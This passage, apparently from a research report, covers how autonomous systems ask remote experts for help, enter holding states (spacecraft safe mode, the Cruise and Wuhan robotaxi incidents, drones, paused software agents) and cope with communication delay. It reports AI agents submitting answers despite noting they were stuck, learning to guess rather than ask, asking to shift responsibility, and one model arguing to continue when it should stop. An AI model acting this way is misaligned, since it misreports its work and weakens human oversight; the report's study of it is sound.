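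- The mentor answers before the agent has to act.

Without the third assumption, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another, so the agent has to guess in every region it has not asked about.

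When all the assumptions hold, a fairly simple algorithm is enough. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies, checks them against the mentor at random moments and gives more weight to those that match. Before acting, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

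The second of these can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on questions after *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10 percent of steps when *n* is 1 and 72 percent when *n* is 10, though an agent might ask less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also perform a task well when some errors are permanent. There, too, the mentor answers before the agent acts.

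A remote expert cannot answer as promptly as the proof requires. The proof works because the agent never has to guess in an unfamiliar situation. If the answer takes ten steps to arrive, the agent must act ten times without help in the kind of situation where guessing is most dangerous. If the situation has also changed by a distance *d* since the agent asked, following the answer can add up to *L* × *d* to the risk. The guarantee might still hold if waiting were always safe and little changed in the meantime, but safety would then depend on the system's holding state instead of a prompt answer.

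### Testing whether agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice that they lack information and ask for it. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five facts in each. For instance, a request for "quick pit stops" in a racing database might not define "quick". The agents could put questions to another language model playing a colleague. It supplied the missing fact if the question was about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

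The table shows the results for the database tasks, in percent. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
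| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

The models solved 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks when given all the facts, but only 1 to 9 percent when they had to ask for missing facts. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with a common choice without noticing that anything is missing.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 percent of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Most gaps became visible only during the work. When the researchers stopped Opus from inspecting the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. An agent required to ask all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most gaps.

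Some newer models do much better. In the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80. But GPT 5.6 Sol scores 32, lower than the earlier GPT 5.5 at 40, although their margins of error overlap. In one respect the test is easier than handling a novel anomaly, because the simulated colleague answers immediately and knows the answer to every relevant question.

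Deployed agents appear to ask for help more often when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, which included offering a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), and getting approval (11 percent). Only the diagnostic requests look much like the help that a novel anomaly requires. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

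Users complain more about agents that fail to ask than about agents that ask needlessly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of failures in Reddit posts. In 276 of them an agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on. These counts do not show how common each failure is. In the paper's survey of 73 users, there was no correlation between how often Reddit posts mention a type of failure and how many people have experienced it. Users also always see a needless question, but they may not notice that an agent failed to ask until something breaks.

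### What the training rewards

An agent can learn never to ask for help if its training rewards only finished tasks. Suppose it earns 1 point for a correct result and nothing otherwise, and asking ends the attempt. A guess with a 10 percent chance of success is then worth 0.1 points on average and a question is worth nothing, so the agent learns to guess. To teach the rule from the start of this section, the score would have to match how bad each outcome is, with 0 for a correct action, −100 for a wrong one and −5 for a question. Training on human preferences may also discourage questions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites earlier work that traces models' failure to ask clarifying questions to the preference data used to train them.

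Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding its questions, with no reward for solving the task. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. The evidence is limited, since each test used only 30 tasks. *SpeakRL* (2025) similarly reports that rewarding good clarifying questions led to more completed tasks and shorter dialogues.

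Rewarding questions can lead an agent to ask about everything. With the point values that Trinh and colleagues used, a question by itself raises the agent's expected score if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant, so an agent could ask three irrelevant questions for each relevant one without losing points. That may be acceptable with a simulated colleague but not with a busy expert. Their benchmark score therefore combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5 percent. *SAFETY SENTRY* notes, drawing on older research on automation, that besides losing time, people who see too many confirmation requests begin to approve them automatically.

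An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate when it should stop looking. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25 percent chance of success. This falls to 17 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two, so it soon becomes better to ask. The agent can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In simulations of three or four agents sharing one person, a policy that coordinated searches and questions cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

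Another problem is that an agent may ask for help in order to shed responsibility. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists accepting responsibility for a judgement among the things agents ask of people. This is reasonable if the person is better able to judge. But suppose that training penalises an agent for its own errors and not for errors that a human approved. With the figures used above, an agent that is 60 percent confident faces an expected penalty of 40 if it acts alone, but only 5 if it asks and anyone says yes, even someone who knows less than the agent. There seems to be no experiment on how often models learn this habit.

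Designers could discourage it by giving a wrong action the same penalty whether or not a human approved it. An agent would then gain from asking only if the answer made success at least 5 percentage points more likely. Designers could also reward a question according to how much the answer helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a training method called CIGAsk that does this. A separate reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio. A reply that raises the probability from 20 to 80 percent earns a reward of about 1.4, while a bare "go ahead" would normally add no information and earn about zero. The calculation requires the correct answer, so designers could train an agent this way on faults that engineers have already solved, but not on a fault that nobody understands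 yet.

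## Keeping the system safe while it waits

After an agent asks for help, it still has to do something until the answer arrives, and stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. A good holding state has to do four things:

- Stop the harm from growing, or at least slow it enough for help to arrive.
- Keep power and communication alive, so that the expert can reach the system and the system can act on the answer.
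- Preserve evidence for the diagnosis. Restarting a computer often clears the memory that would have explained the fault.
- Stay reversible, so that the system can resume its work or change to another plan.

These aims can conflict. Running sensors and a radio for the expert drains the battery, and undoing half-finished work can erase evidence of what went wrong. Holding also has drawbacks, because the system's normal work stops and its surroundings keep changing.

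### Spacecraft safe mode

When a spacecraft enters safe mode, its software interrupts the stored command sequence and switches off scientific instruments and other nonessential equipment. It keeps the radio, essential heaters and basic control of where the craft points running. Most craft first turn their solar panels towards the Sun, because their batteries may last only hours, and then try to contact Earth. A craft that cannot aim precisely can use a small antenna with a wide beam, which works in many orientations but carries data slowly.

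A spacecraft with a broken receiver could wait forever for a command, because it cannot tell whether the receiver has failed or no one on Earth is transmitting. Many spacecraft therefore run a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software tries the backup receiver or another antenna.

New Horizons has a nuclear power source, so it did not depend on sunlight when it entered safe mode on 4 July 2015. Most of its stored data survived the switch to the backup computer. According to Lakdawalla's notes from NASA's briefing, the team later restarted the interrupted compression and saved all the uncompressed data. But the switch was not easy to reverse. With each exchange taking nine hours round trip, the full recovery took nearly three days.

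The probe kept moving towards Pluto, covering more than a third of the remaining distance in the four days between its last picture before the fault and its next one. The lost observations included 16 images from its long-range camera, three of them for navigation. Some were lost because Alan Stern, the mission's leader, gave up all the observations planned before the flyby sequence so that the team could concentrate on the recovery. He judged that distant pictures mattered much less than the ones the probe would take from 100 times closer. During the flyby, taking observations would have mattered more than stopping to recover from a fault, so the designers had disabled safe mode for that period.

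### The driverless car's "minimal risk condition"

Engineers call a driverless car's holding state a minimal risk condition. The term comes from a standard by the engineering association SAE International, which defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal. For example, a car stopped across a railway line would be stable and stopped, but a train could hit it.

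Cars can reach this condition in several ways. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. The table is based on the description in Cruise (2024), a filing with a California regulator.

| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs service | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns to base |
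| 3 | Fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car with a more serious fault has fewer places where it can stop, so the most badly damaged cars are likely to wait in the most dangerous places.

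In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked several companies about their remote assistance, including what happens when the connection fails. If no specialist responds, Aurora's driverless trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional said that if nobody can solve a car's problem remotely, the car stays stopped and field staff may go to it. The companies were describing how their designs should work, not reporting test results.

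### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with no one inside. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

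Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to carry out a technical analysis. Cruise filed both reports in January 2024. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car carried out a holding manoeuvre that its designers had intended for a different situation.

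The software chose its response partly by where it located the collision on the car. Just before the impact, the woman was so close that the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and kept the car moving.

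The car never identified the person underneath it. The dragging ended because a check for faults in the car itself detected one rear wheel turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If it had stayed where it first stopped for even ten seconds, they would have had some time to see what had happened. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and should not move until it knows the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have preferred to have the car move because the company had faced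 heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic.

Not all other companies have adopted this rule. Waymo replied that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it. An alert should reach the worker in about a tenth of a second, but nobody can interpret a crash scene that quickly. Moving at once may be justified on a freeway, where a stopped car may soon be hit again. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, such as the one in San Francisco, pausing for a few seconds does little harm and could prevent a terrible injury.

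Cruise also handled the evidence badly. Minutes after the crash, the car sent a 14-second video that left out the dragging. A 45-second version showing it was available at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished processing. Meanwhile, a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. The holding state had preserved the evidence, but the company's leaders spent the night working from an account that didn't include the dragging.

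### Wuhan, March 2026

Stopping in place can also go wrong. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. *The day the robotaxis froze* (Tech Brew, 2026) describes how they stopped without pulling over, some of them in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

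A screen in one car showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, AP reported. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually opened the door and left. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One man spent nearly two hours in a car on an expressway. He needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026).

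The police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction". According to a Chinese technology column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this. By September it had still not published the cause or its remedies, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

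If the column is right, the cars entered a holding state because they had lost their link, and then needed that link to get out of it. Their cameras and steering may have been working normally, in which case the cars could have used their own sensors to leave the fast lane and park, as the American companies say their cars are designed to do. A draft mandatory standard that Chinese officials completed in June would require a car's own system to control it safely when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

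After the stoppage, Baidu's Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan for about four months and then returned only to some outlying districts. China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that it allowed them again in July. Waymo cars had blocked streets in a similar way during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

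### A drone that loses its link

A drone cannot simply stop, so its designers or operators program a sequence of actions for the loss of its control link. A typical sequence for a small drone is:

1. After a few seconds without a signal, hover in place, because many interruptions end by themselves.
2. If the link does not return, climb to a preset height that should clear trees and buildings.
3. Fly to the launch site or another preset landing place.
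4. Land there, or earlier if the battery is nearly empty.

A fixed-wing drone circles instead of hovering. Either way, waiting uses energy that the drone may need to fly home. Suppose a drone has 20 minutes of battery left, is 4.8 kilometres from home, flies at 10 metres a second and must keep 3 minutes in reserve. The flight home takes 8 minutes, so the drone can wait for 9 minutes. With a headwind of 4 metres a second, the flight home takes more than 13 minutes, so the drone can wait for less than 4. A fixed waiting time that is safe on a calm day could therefore cause a crash on a windy one.

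The response also has to be predictable. Other pilots and air traffic controllers cannot talk to a drone that has lost its link, so they need to know in advance where it will go. A drone that calculated a better route by itself might be harder to avoid.

Most weaknesses of this design come from assumptions that were true at take-off. If the operator launched the drone from a boat that has since moved, the drone will return to open water. Interference that blocks the control link may also block satellite navigation, and then the drone cannot find its way home. If the link keeps returning for a second at a time, the drone may switch back and forth between its pilot's commands and its programmed response. Designers can prevent this by requiring a steady link for some time before the pilot regains control.

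### Pausing a software agent

A software agent can usually stop without falling or blocking a road, but it may leave its work half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. After 4,000 records, the totals stop matching and it cannot find out why. A safe pause takes several steps, and the order matters:

1. Freeze writes. A program outside the agent withdraws its permission to change anything but lets it keep reading, so that it can go on investigating. The freeze must also cover any scripts or other agents it has started, which would otherwise keep running.
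2. Save the state. The program copies the logs, both databases and the agent's list of completed and planned steps to storage that the agent cannot edit.
3. Roll back unfinished changes. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, so the software can cancel an unfinished one.
4. Release the locks. A lock stops other programs from changing a record while the agent is working on it. If the agent waits six hours for an expert without releasing its locks, those programs may have to wait too.

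Rolling back before saving the state could destroy evidence of the fault. Releasing the locks before rolling back could let other programs use half-finished data.

Rolling back also has limits. An agent can't unsend an email, and a refund returns the money from a mistaken payment but doesn't erase the payment. If the agent moved each record in a separate transaction, the first 4,000 moves are already committed and can't be rolled back. Moving those records back would be a new operation that might overwrite orders customers have placed since. It may be safer to leave the 4,000 records where they are and have the shop's software check both databases until the expert replies.

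Resuming after a pause can cause new errors. Many systems make locks expire after a set time, so an agent that resumes late may act as if it still holds a lock that has passed to another program. The database can guard against this by giving each new lock a higher number and rejecting any change that arrives with an old number. The agent should also compare the current data with its saved copy before it continues, because its next planned step may no longer make sense.

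### Choices for the designer

A single holding state is easier to test than several, and the system can enter it without knowing what is wrong, which is a great advantage with a novel anomaly because the system's diagnosis is likely to be mistaken. But no single state suits every situation. Stopping at once would have been right for the Cruise car but was wrong for the cars in Wuhan. With several states, the system has to choose one, and the Cruise car chose wrongly because it had misread the collision. Designers can reduce this risk by having the system start in the state that requires the least knowledge and move to a better one only after further checks. A car that has hit something would stop first, then pull over only after its sensors or a remote worker confirmed that nobody was in the way.

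Companies differ on whether remote staff may move a stopped car. Aurora's specialists can only give advice. Tesla lets remote operators drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph, according to its reply to Markey. At Waymo, specially trained workers can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 nobody had done so outside training. These controls let a company clear a lane without waiting for field staff, but they also let a mistaken operator or an intruder move the car.

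Keeping a system in its holding state should be easier than releasing it. Eight minutes after the Cruise crash, emergency workers asked remote staff through the car's communication system to keep the car still while they freed the woman. A request like that should take effect immediately, whoever makes it. Releasing the system should require someone with authority and a fresh check of the surroundings. A software agent should not be able to release itself, since Claude Mythos 5 showed how an agent can find arguments for continuing despite evidence that it should stop.

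Every holding state also has a time limit. After San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, Waymo cars stuck in traffic apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road, and staff and firefighters took several hours to clear them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car should therefore leave for a parking place or charger while it still has enough energy to get there, even if nobody has answered. The designer has to set this energy reserve in advance and allow for slow traffic, just as a drone's reserve has to allow for wind.

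## How delay changes what a remote expert can do

How long a system has to hold depends on the response time, which is the sum of the link delay, the wait for a free expert, and the time the expert spends working on the fault. The wait for an expert can be long when many systems ask at once.

Diagnosing a hard fault takes several exchanges because the expert needs the result of each test to choose the next one. Suppose a diagnosis needs ten tests, and the expert thinks about each for three minutes. Over an instant link, this takes 30 minutes. With a round-trip delay of 14 seconds it takes about 32 minutes, and with a round-trip delay of 44 minutes, nearly eight hours.

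If the expert could request all ten tests in one message, the last case would take only 74 minutes. But that works only if no test depends on the result of an earlier one, which is unlikely when nobody understands the fault. A long link delay therefore slows the diagnosis of a new kind of fault much more than it slows a request for permission, which needs only one exchange.

### Link delays on the road, at the Moon and at Mars

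The table gives one-way link delays. The figures for cars are averages unless marked otherwise.

| Link | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility car | 0.10 to 0.14 seconds, 0.5 at worst |
| Waymo car, staff in the US | 0.15 seconds |
| Nuro car | 0.2 seconds |
| Waymo car, staff overseas | 0.25 seconds |
| Motional car | 0.3 seconds to the worker, 0.08 back |
| Zoox car | 0.33 seconds at worst |
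| Crew at the Moon (expected) | 2 to 7 seconds |
| Crew at Mars | 3 to 22 minutes |

The car figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers to his questions about remote assistance. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Motional's delay is longer from car to worker than from worker to car, presumably because the car sends video and the worker sends only short instructions.

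At 30 mph, a car travels 2 metres in 0.15 seconds and nearly 7 metres in half a second. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but adds that neither research nor any federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. That limit could reasonably be higher, because a remote driver has to correct the car's path continuously, whereas the answer to "is this lane closed?" usually stays true for minutes.

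Distance accounts for only part of the delay in communicating with the Moon. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, and Apollo crews had a round-trip delay of about 3 seconds. For Artemis, NASA's current programme of crewed lunar flights, Parisi and colleagues expect a round-trip delay of 4 to 14 seconds. Their earlier work attributes the increase to added delays in the Deep Space Network. At 14 seconds, equipment along the way would account for about four-fifths of the delay.

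NASA's researchers disagree on the lunar delay, however. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 12 seconds one way, which would make the round trip 8 to 24 seconds. It lists the signal's path through the lunar lander and the use of laser links among the major unknowns.

Mars is between 34 million and 250 million miles away, so a signal takes between 6 and about 45 minutes to make the round trip. When Mars passes behind the Sun, the Sun blocks communication for nearly two weeks. Larger messages also take longer to arrive. Ross Elder commanded NASA's 378-day Mars habitat simulation, which ended on 31 October 2026. He told Kluger (2026), in *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*, that adding a thumbs-up emoji to an email would delay it by another four minutes, because the emoji made a four-megabyte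 file. At that rate, attaching a few photographs of a broken part could double the time a crew's request took to arrive.

### How much of the wait is human

The link delay made up 43 percent of New Horizons' wait for its first commands, and it makes up 73 percent of the wait in the hypothetical Mars fault described earlier. But for most systems on or near Earth, almost all of the wait is the time people take to respond.

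The ISS cooling failure of 2013 is an extreme case in which a faster link would have saved almost no time. Controllers could send commands to the station almost instantly, but they still needed 12 days of round-the-clock work in four shifts to investigate and fix the fault, according to Parisi and colleagues. Engineers spent part of that time going through historical and manufacturing data that existed only on the ground.

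The same is probably true of driverless cars, although the companies' figures leave out how long a worker takes to look at the scene and answer. After the Cruise crash, remote staff took up to five seconds just to connect to the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises Waymo for employing remote staff overseas, partly because their link delay is two-thirds longer. The extra delay is a tenth of a second each way, which matters little if the worker needs several seconds to understand why the car has stopped. How busy the workers are could matter much more, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

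Operators on Earth can shorten the response time mainly by having enough experts available and sending them data they can understand quickly. For a crew at Mars, reducing the number of exchanges saves more time.

### What mission control loses as the delay grows

Parisi and colleagues (2023) searched records of Apollo and ISS incidents for moments when mission control had to act or give directions quickly. They then considered whether the same response would still have worked with a longer communication delay. From these cases, they worked out which tasks would have to move from mission control to the crew.

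| Round-trip delay | What the ground can no longer do |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Steer the vehicle or control anything else that depends on touch |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Watch a crew closely enough to stop a mistake |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Make some of the time-critical decisions |
| About 10 minutes | Manage the vehicle continuously and respond at once to unexpected faults |

With a delay of more than about 10 minutes, ground teams can still analyse data and plan, since neither requires real-time conversation. The researchers call the thresholds "notional" because, when they wrote, no crew had flown with a delay longer than Apollo's 3 seconds. The order in which ground teams lose tasks is more plausible than the exact thresholds, which must also depend on how fast each task is.

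Delay can make a remote expert's warning arrive too late. On Apollo 16, controllers watching a moonwalk on video saw loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his partner to fasten them before they caught on something. With a delay of 6 seconds each way, controllers would have seen the straps 6 seconds late and their warning would have taken another 6 seconds to arrive, by which time the straps might already have caught.

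On Apollo 13, a single controller dictated the shortened procedure while talking to three astronauts at once. One astronaut read the steps back for confirmation, and another broke in to ask how they would know the fuel cell was failing. The researchers think this exchange could have failed with a round-trip delay of even 5 to 14 seconds, because replies to one astronaut would have arrived in the middle of another's question.

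They also imagined the ISS cooling failure on a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth. Four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms. Two of them would restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking, while the other two decided which equipment to switch off before it overheated. Ground controllers would not risk sending commands without knowing the ship's current state.

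The first advice from Earth could not arrive until 40 minutes after the pump stopped. In the real incident, controllers realised after half an hour that restarting the pump had not solved the problem. A crew following the same course would have known this for ten minutes by the time the first message arrived, and that message would probably have been about the restart.

The experts on Earth would become useful again once the crew had made the ship safe. Fifty exchanges with a round trip of 44 minutes would add about a day and a half to an investigation that took 12 days. Parisi and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic, and expect the crew to take over the creative problem-solving that mission control now does almost alone. Both views can be right if who solves the problem depends on how soon the fault will do harm. The crew would have to solve a fault that will destroy the ship in three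 hours, but if they can hold a fault off for two weeks, the specialists on Earth would still probably do most of the analysis.

For an AI agent, the number of actions it takes before a correction arrives matters more than the number of seconds. An astronaut who takes one step every 20 seconds completes less than one step during a 14-second round trip. An agent that acts every five seconds completes 240 actions while an on-call engineer takes 20 minutes to answer, even if the link delay is a fraction of a second. By this measure, the engineer is in much the same position as mission control with a crew near Mars and can offer mainly analysis and planning. But a software agent can often pause its work, which lets the engineer make decisions again, while a spacecraft with a failing cooling loop keeps getting hotter or colder.

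### Slower repairs, but perhaps fewer wrong ones

Karasinski and colleagues summarise 15 studies of how delay affects tasks relevant to spaceflight, and several of these studies concern faults.

In a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier (2014), teams had to repair simulated system failures with either no communication delay or a five-minute delay each way. The delay made repairs significantly slower, mainly for teams that communicated by voice. But the data also suggested that teams without a delay may have been more likely to make incorrect repairs. One possible reason, which the study did not establish, is that people who can ask again immediately are more inclined to try their first idea, while those who expect a ten-minute wait for a reply check their reasoning first. A slower, correct repair is useful only if it can be finished before the fault causes harm.

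Longer delays can also make the experts calmer. In field trials of simulated Mars exploration, Stevens and colleagues (2019) found that scientists on the support team made more "frantic" decisions with a one-way delay of five minutes than with a longer one. At five minutes, they rushed to give advice because they still hoped to influence what the explorers were doing. With the longer delay, they knew they had less influence and worked in a more measured way. Another study from the same series of trials compared one-way delays of five and ten minutes and found little or no difference. Once experts can no longer intervene in time, doubling the delay may do little further harm to this kind of work.

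Much longer delays seem to impair the handling of unexpected problems more than routine work. In *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, Diamond, Leon and de León (2025) studied the people on the ground during a 21-day simulated mission, part of which had a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes.

| Measure | Real time | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
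| All tasks left incomplete | 0% | 16.7% |
| Routine tasks left incomplete | 0% | 12.5% |
| Off-nominal tasks left incomplete | 0% | 33.3% |
| Task forms with errors | 1 | 6 |
| Workload rating, routine tasks | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Workload rating, off-nominal tasks | 52.8 | 58.7 |

The delay raised the controllers' workload by about 5 points for both routine tasks and "off-nominal" ones, in which something had gone wrong. Going from a routine task to an off-nominal one raised it by about 20 points. The controllers also reported more stress during off-nominal tasks, but the delay made no significant difference to their stress.

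The study was small, and Diamond and colleagues call it exploratory. The smallest numbers that fit all three percentages are 24 routine and 6 off-nominal tasks, so "a third" may mean only two tasks. Two tasks are too few to estimate how often a delay of this length would keep a team from resolving a real fault.

### Guiding someone else's hands

Hurst and colleagues (2015) tested a task that depends on close guidance, in which an ultrasound expert directed people with no ultrasound training as they moved the probe over a patient's body. According to Karasinski and colleagues, a one-way delay of 2.5 seconds did not affect the expert's ability to get images good enough for a diagnosis. They caution that longer delays could, especially in procedures that involve more than finding standard, easily recognised images.

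This result does not quite fit NASA's scheme. The delay was 2.5 seconds each way, or 5 seconds round trip, which is about where the ground should begin to lose oversight. But mistakes in an ultrasound examination are easy to correct. If the probe slides too far, the expert sees it a few seconds later and asks for it to be moved back, and no harm is done. On Apollo 16, a late warning could have meant damaged equipment. Oversight therefore probably remains possible at longer delays when mistakes are reversible, which would also apply to a software agent working on a copy of the data.

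Even short delays may disrupt faster conversations. Vu and colleagues (2014) asked experienced air traffic controllers to direct simulated drones by voice, with a one-way delay of either one or five seconds. The controllers rated the longer delay as less acceptable. However, Parisi and colleagues point out that the people playing the drone pilots worked for the researchers, and that the tasks had little in common with those of a space crew.

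### When the right information does not get through

Delay can also keep information from reaching the person who needs it. Several studies of this took place in HERA, a sealed habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four volunteers live for 30 to 45 days as if on a space mission. Tanaka and colleagues (2020) measured how many messages reached their destination when members of a larger team had to route them. Four out of five arrived when there was no delay, but only one in five arrived when the one-way delay was 180 seconds. The sender needed at least six minutes to learn from across the link that a message had gone astray, which may explain part of the loss.

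In a later HERA study, *Organizing for Mars* (Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023), nine four-person crews designed a well for Mars with outside specialists. In each session, a crew worked with eight new participants in university laboratories, and the twelve had 30 to 45 minutes to find the design that would produce the most clean water. Geologists, engineers and other specialists each held part of the necessary information. The one-way communication delay was 0, 60 or 180 seconds.

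With a delay, people spent longer on one task before switching to another. Lungeanu and colleagues also mapped who relied on whom for information. Teams with more of these connections did better under delay, but the number of connections made no measurable difference in real time. A plausible explanation is that a person who asks the wrong specialist in real time can immediately ask another, while under delay each wrong choice wastes a round trip. However, the researchers varied the delay but not the connections, so better teams may simply have formed more of them. If the explanation is right, an autonomous system should have a list, prepared in advance, of which expert to ask about each subsystem.

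In *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams*, Carter, Lungeanu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the harm, arguing that delay stops people from concentrating on the same thing at the same time. In their study, crews in HERA worked with participants at Michigan State University who played mission control. Delay reduced shared attention, which reduced performance, but teams with more experience of the task suffered less.

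The researchers then built a computer model of such teams and varied its conditions. In the model, simple messages and shared leadership also helped preserve attention. Only the benefit of experience also has support from the human participants, so the other two are better read as predictions. Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026) lists training ideas based on all three, such as building trust between crew and controllers before the flight.

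Karasinski and colleagues report from interviews that HERA crews ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or unrelated to their current task. An AI agent might instead follow an instruction that was right 20 minutes earlier but no longer is. Stating the time that the advice refers to would help in both cases.

### Astronauts with diagnostic software

*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment with astronauts and experienced flight controllers in May and June 2012. Crews of four worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, with eight controllers supporting them. Some runs were routine, some included equipment failures and some included a medical emergency. The experiment mainly compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds.

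Each crew first worked with voice communication, simple alarms and procedures in static documents, much as on the ISS. They then repeated the same kinds of run with new tools:

- Diagnostic software traced electrical faults to their likely source and recommended a procedure.
- An electronic procedure display showed both crew and ground which step an astronaut had reached.
- A text channel let people reread messages they had missed.

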